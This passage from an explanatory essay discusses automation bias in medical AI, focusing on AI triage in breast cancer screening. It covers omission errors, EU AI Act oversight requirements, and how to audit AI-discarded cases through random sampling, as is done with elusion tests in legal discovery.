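### Keeping a skill and using it

Neither colonoscopy study counted the polyps that both the AI and the doctor missed. Both studies measured how well doctors search without AI, not how well they search while it is running. In Skitka's first experiment, students with an aid could presumably see the unannounced events as well as students without one, but they missed far more of them because they weren't looking.

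Suppose an AI marks 90% of polyps, and a doctor who searches properly finds 80% of those it leaves unmarked. Together they miss 2% of all polyps. If the doctor's skill declines so that she finds only 70% of the unmarked ones, they miss 3%. If her skill stays the same but she properly searches only half of what the AI leaves unmarked, they miss 6%. In this example, a lapse in searching causes more misses than a moderate loss of skill. But skill limits how much searching can achieve, because a doctor who can't recognise a flat polyp won't find it by looking longer.

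The total detection rate can hide a lapse of this kind. The experienced Norwegian doctors had a finding in 28.3% of examinations before AI and 26.7% with it. The AI may have marked nothing that these doctors would have missed, or it may have found some polyps for them while they found fewer on their own. To tell which happened, researchers would need to know which polyps the AI had marked, and to examine the same patients again for polyps that both the doctors and the AI had missed.

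Research on newer medical AI often measures only whether people follow wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 microscope images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in about 7% of cases, experts changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing the AI's estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

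These are commission errors. The AI gave an estimate for every image, so the experts never had to notice something it had failed to flag. A hospital therefore can't use the 7% figure to judge how many tumours its radiologists would overlook on scans that an AI had left unmarked. The experiment also did not test accountability, training with AI errors or AI-free periods. Rosbach and colleagues note that studies of automation bias in medical experts remain scarce.

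### When the law requires awareness

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI in high-risk settings, and *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that these include diagnostic AI. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, which the Act calls "automation bias".

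Awareness of automation bias has done little to reduce omission errors. Explaining the bias to Skitka's student crews measurably reduced only their commission errors. The Act's wording also fits commission errors better, since it refers specifically to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. An overseer can know that she might trust a recommendation too readily and still have no reason to open a file if the system has made no recommendation about it.

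The same article also requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits and monitor its operation, including to detect anomalies. This requirement is closer to what is needed to prevent omissions. A hospital could meet it by adding scans with known tumours to those its AI leaves unmarked, then telling radiologists which tumours they missed. The experiments support this approach at least weakly. The hospital could meet the awareness requirement with a training slide at far lower cost, but that would probably change very little.

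*What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* argues that the workflow must be designed to keep the human actively involved, and that merely including one is not enough. It adds that hospitals must maintain pathologists' expertise even as AI handles more cases, because nobody can oversee a diagnosis they could not make themselves. The Act does not settle who is responsible when such a shared decision goes wrong. A radiologist who misses a tumour that the AI also missed may therefore be the one who has to explain it, even if her schedule gave her no time to look.

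## What can be done when the missed case never reaches the operator?

A radiologist can find a tumour that the AI left unmarked only if she can see the scan. In the classic experiments, a more watchful person could catch what the automation had missed, because Skitka's students could see the gauge in its red zone and the Berlin students could open the readings that revealed a fault. But some AI systems filter cases before anyone looks at them. If the AI wrongly discards an email or a mammogram, the reviewer never sees it, so examining the remaining cases more carefully won't help her find it.

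If the operator never sees a missed case, the three remedies have to be applied to the cases the AI discarded. Managers can be held accountable for how their organisation audits those cases, auditors can train on the AI's known misses, and people can regularly review a sample of what the AI has cleared. These suggestions are inferences from experiments in which the evidence was still available to the operator, and none of those experiments tested whether accountability or training improves an audit.

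### From two readers to none

Most European countries have two radiologists read every screening mammogram, although more than 99% show no cancer. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* describes the appeal of a "rule-out" device, an AI that picks out very low-risk mammograms so that radiologists have fewer to read. Four screening projects with results from 2025 or 2026 differ in how much of the reading they leave to radiologists.

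*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI in Germany that tags low-risk exams as "normal" but leaves them in the radiologists' worklist. In the Swedish trial described in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), all but the highest-scoring exams went to one radiologist instead of two. Copenhagen also has one radiologist read low-risk exams, according to *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening* (Vejborg, 2026). *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which nobody read the low-risk exams under the AI strategy.

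| Where | Radiologists who read a low-risk exam | Reduction in readings | Cancers found per 1,000 women, with AI and without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2 | Not measured | 6.7 and 5.7 |
| Sweden | 1 | 44% | 6.1 and 5.1 |
| Copenhagen | 1 | 33.5% | 8.2 and 7.0 |
| Spain | 0 | 63.6% | 7.3 and 6.3 |

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports the Swedish detection rates, which cover the first 80,033 women. With AI, each of the four projects found about one more cancer per 1,000 women, but we can learn little from these totals about the cleared exams. The AI also helped radiologists with suspicious images, so the total could rise even if more cancers went unnoticed in the low-risk ones. In Spain, the share of women recalled for further tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

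Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a better measure of what screening misses. In the Swedish trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so a large increase in missed cancers is unlikely. But a radiologist still read every exam in that trial, so it can't show what happens when no radiologist reads an exam.

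Human readers have found cancers in exams that an AI had cleared, 14 among 53,438 low-risk exams in Copenhagen and 20 among 154,891 exams in Germany. The German figure is one cancer per 7,700 exams, and one radiologist would need about 84 hours to read that many at the average of 39 seconds each. Under the rule for when a check is worthwhile, a service short of radiologists might reasonably spend those hours elsewhere. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the exams tagged as normal, the AI group's advantage in cancers found would have shrunk only from 17.6% to 16.7%.

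### How many discarded cases to check

A service that stops reading low-risk cases needs another way to learn what it is missing. The usual method is to review a random sample of those cases.

In the earlier example, the automation flagged 47 of the 50 problems in 1,000 cases. Suppose an AI filter does equally well with 100,000 cases. It passes 4,700 to people and discards 95,300, including 300 problems that it missed (0.31%). The chance that a random sample of n discarded cases contains at least one of them is about

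1 − (1 − 0.00315)ⁿ.

A sample of 300 has a 61% chance of including at least one missed problem, so nearly four in ten such audits would find nothing, even though the AI had missed 300 problems. The auditor would need a sample of about 950 to raise the chance to 95%.

An audit that finds no misses still puts an upper limit on the miss rate. If the auditor checked n cases, the 95% upper limit is roughly 3/n, because at that rate a sample of n would contain no misses only about 5% of the time.

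Both calculations assume that reviewers recognise every miss. If they recognise only half, the audit will find, on average, half the misses in its sample, and the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

| Cases sampled | Chance of finding a miss, if reviewers recognise all | If they recognise half | Most misses there could be after finding none, if reviewers recognise all | If they recognise half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
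| 300 | 61% | 38% | about 950 | about 1,900 |
| 950 | 95% | 78% | about 300 | about 600 |
| 1,900 | 99.7% | 95% | about 150 | about 300 |

An audit that does find misses gives only a rough estimate of how many there are. Three misses in a sample of 950 would be consistent with a total of about 60 to 880. The auditor would also have recovered only three of the 300 missed cases. To recover more, someone has to act on the result, for example by changing the AI's cut-off so more cases reach people.

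Breast cancer is so rare that audits need much larger samples. In *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*, Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025) applied an AI to Norwegian exams that two radiologists had already read. The 70% of exams with the lowest scores included 107 cancers that the radiologists had found, or about one in 6,650 exams, and 625 interval cancers. Reviewers as good as those radiologists would therefore need to read about 20,000 of these exams for a 95% chance of finding a cancer. With a sample of 950, their chance would be only 13%.

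Many of the interval cancers were probably invisible at screening, so rereading images can't replace following up the women. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists reviewed the screening images of 119 interval cancers and saw signs in only 37. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists judged 8 of 46 to be clear misses and 19 to be true negatives.

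An auditor can find more misses per hour by concentrating on cases just below the AI's cut-off. Of the 107 Norwegian cancers, 86 were in exams scoring between the 50th and 70th percentiles, or about one per 2,400 exams, compared with one per 24,000 in the lowest half. The auditor still has to sample both groups and weight the results by group size, because sampling only near the cut-off would greatly overstate the overall miss rate.

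It is easiest to count misses before removing the human readers. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026) ran an AI in the background in Aberdeen while two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women without seeing its results. The researchers then worked out which cancers the service would have missed if the AI had replaced the second reader whenever it agreed with the first. One version would have missed one of the 106 cancers that routine reading found, and a more cautious version would have missed none. Finding no misses among 106 cancers is still compatible with a miss rate of about 3%. The simulation also couldn't show whether the first reader would become less careful if the AI actually replaced the second.

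### Discarded documents in lawsuits

Lawyers already audit discarded documents. In US litigation, each side must hand over relevant documents, and lawyers often use software or keyword searches to choose which ones people will read. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, a professional association for specialists in this work, defines an elusion test as reviewing a random sample of the documents that a party plans neither to hand over nor to have people review. The share of relevant documents in the sample gives an estimate of how many relevant documents were discarded overall.

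Courts sometimes order these tests. In the patent dispute *Deal Genius v. O2COOL*, a January 2023 order required Deal Genius to redo its searches and then test the documents those searches had not matched, according to a ruling reproduced by FindLaw. e-Discovery Team's *Elusion Random Sample Test Ordered Under Rule 26(g)* describes another case, in which Judge Johnston ordered a sample of about 2,400 documents and rejected the argument that this would be too costly.

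A sample of 2,400 with no relevant documents would put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 0.125%. In a discard pile of a million documents, that could still mean 1,250 missed ones. The number missed also has to be compared with the number the party found. Deal Genius handed over 54 documents after redoing its searches. If a party had found 54 relevant documents and discarded 10,000, a miss rate of 0.5% would mean that it had overlooked 50, or nearly half of all the relevant documents.

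ACEDS warns that an elusion test alone can also make a search look more complete than it is. It recommends sampling the documents that reviewers accepted and rejected as well as those they never saw. People misjudge documents too, and a sample taken only from the discard pile would not reveal their mistakes.

### Who answers for the audit

A reviewer can't reasonably answer for a case she never received, but the people who chose the AI, set its cut-off and decided how many discarded cases to check can answer for those decisions. Consilio's *Sampling Techniques for Litigation and Investigations* (2022) quotes a 2008 ruling that requires similar process accountability of lawyers. A party that selects a search method must be ready to explain its choice, show that the method suits the task, and show that it applied the method properly.

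A screening service could adopt the same standard by recording its cut-off, how it drew the sample, who read the sample, what they found and what the service changed as a result. In a lawsuit, the opposing side has a strong motive to challenge a weak audit, but screening patients seldom have the information to challenge one. An outside body would therefore probably have to examine the records.

Managers could also answer for results, since many missed cancers eventually appear as interval cancers. But this takes years, and de Vries and colleagues do not yet have their three-year follow-up. Interval cancer rates are also noisy. Even with about 106,000 women, the Swedish trial's confidence interval ran from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise, so a single clinic's rate would be weak evidence of whether its manager had set the cut-off well.

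The EU AI Act requires human oversight, which may limit how far a service can remove people. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* notes that regulators still need to define what oversight involves, and that their definition might allow AI alone to read low-risk mammograms. Regulators could require regular audits as a condition of allowing this.

### Training on known misses

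The Berlin students learned from staged failures to look for faults when no alarm had sounded. That training doesn't help someone who only receives the cases an AI has passed on. It could help the auditors and the single radiologist who still reads low-risk exams in Sweden or Copenhagen.

These people can learn what to look for from records of past misses. Among the invasive cancers the Norwegian radiologists found, 35% of those the AI would have cleared appeared as an asymmetry between the breasts, compared with 14% of those it rated most suspicious. Spiculated masses, which have lines radiating from them, made up 22% of the cancers the AI would have cleared and 47% of those rated most suspicious. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) describes a US study in which the cancers an AI missed were often smaller.

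In Copenhagen, all 14 cancers in low-risk exams were new or had changed since the woman's previous mammogram. The radiologists had the earlier images and the AI did not, so training there could stress comparing old and new images. Giving the AI the earlier images might be simpler, but this did not significantly change its overall accuracy in a Norwegian study described in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026).

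A training collection of this kind mostly contains misses that people caught, so auditors may learn little about problems that people and the AI both tend to overlook. Adding interval cancers with visible signs would help. The collection can also go out of date when the AI changes. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that a newer version gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the older one. A service should therefore repeat its audit after an update and replace old examples that the new version would catch.

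### Reviewing cleared cases without the label

Reviewing a sample of the cases the filter cleared resembles a manual block. But operators could keep watching the gauges after a manual block, while reviewers can't watch the cleared cases between audits, so the main benefit has to come from correcting the filter.

The review is only useful if people search the sample properly, and knowing that an AI has cleared it gives them a reason to search less carefully. German radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on exams tagged as normal and 30 seconds on exams with no tag. Part of this difference is probably legitimate, since an exam that is easy for the AI may also be easy for a person. Diagnostic Imaging (2026), reporting on a study of radiologists' eye movements, warns that an AI result with no findings can suppress normal visual search.

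It is unclear from the German cancer counts whether the tag made radiologists miss more cancers. Among the exams that the AI rated normal, radiologists found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 when at least one of them used the AI software, and 0.23 per 1,000 when neither did. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. The radiologists also chose when to use the software, so the two groups of exams may have differed. Those who used it recalled a slightly larger share of these women for further tests (1.2% against 1.1%), which would be surprising if they were only skimming the images.

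Even without a label, reviewers would probably overlook a larger share of the cancers in a sample of exams the AI had cleared, because cancers there are rare. In Germany, radiologists found one cancer per 5,800 exams that the AI had rated normal, so an auditor reading only those exams could work for weeks without seeing a cancer.

Mixing the sample unmarked into the ordinary worklist addresses both problems. Reviewers can't skim the cleared exams if they don't know which ones they are, and they see cancers more often. In a list with equal numbers of cleared and other exams, the German figures imply about one cancer per 140 exams. Mixing adds little work because radiologists have to read the other exams anyway. By contrast, the German software had a separate tab that showed only "normal" exams, one after another, for faster reading.

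The service can plant some of the AI's past misses in the same list to estimate what share of misses its reviewers recognise. If they catch 60% of the planted cases and find three new misses, the best estimate is that the sample contained five new misses.

The case for unmarked mixing is a reasonable inference from research on visual search, but the evidence is indirect. The closest established practice is ACEDS's advice to sample discarded, accepted and rejected documents together, though this is meant to improve the estimate rather than keep reviewers attentive. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* also notes that rarity can make people more ready to report a target as well as less, and that when people don't know how common targets are, the direction can depend on feedback.

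A direct test would have some reviewers read cleared exams with the label and others read them without it, but it would have to be very large. England launched a trial of AI in breast screening in November 2026 that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). If an AI cleared the same share of exams as in Germany, and radiologists found cancers in them at the same rate, there would be only about 70 cancers to compare, so even a trial of that size could reliably detect only a large effect of removing the label.
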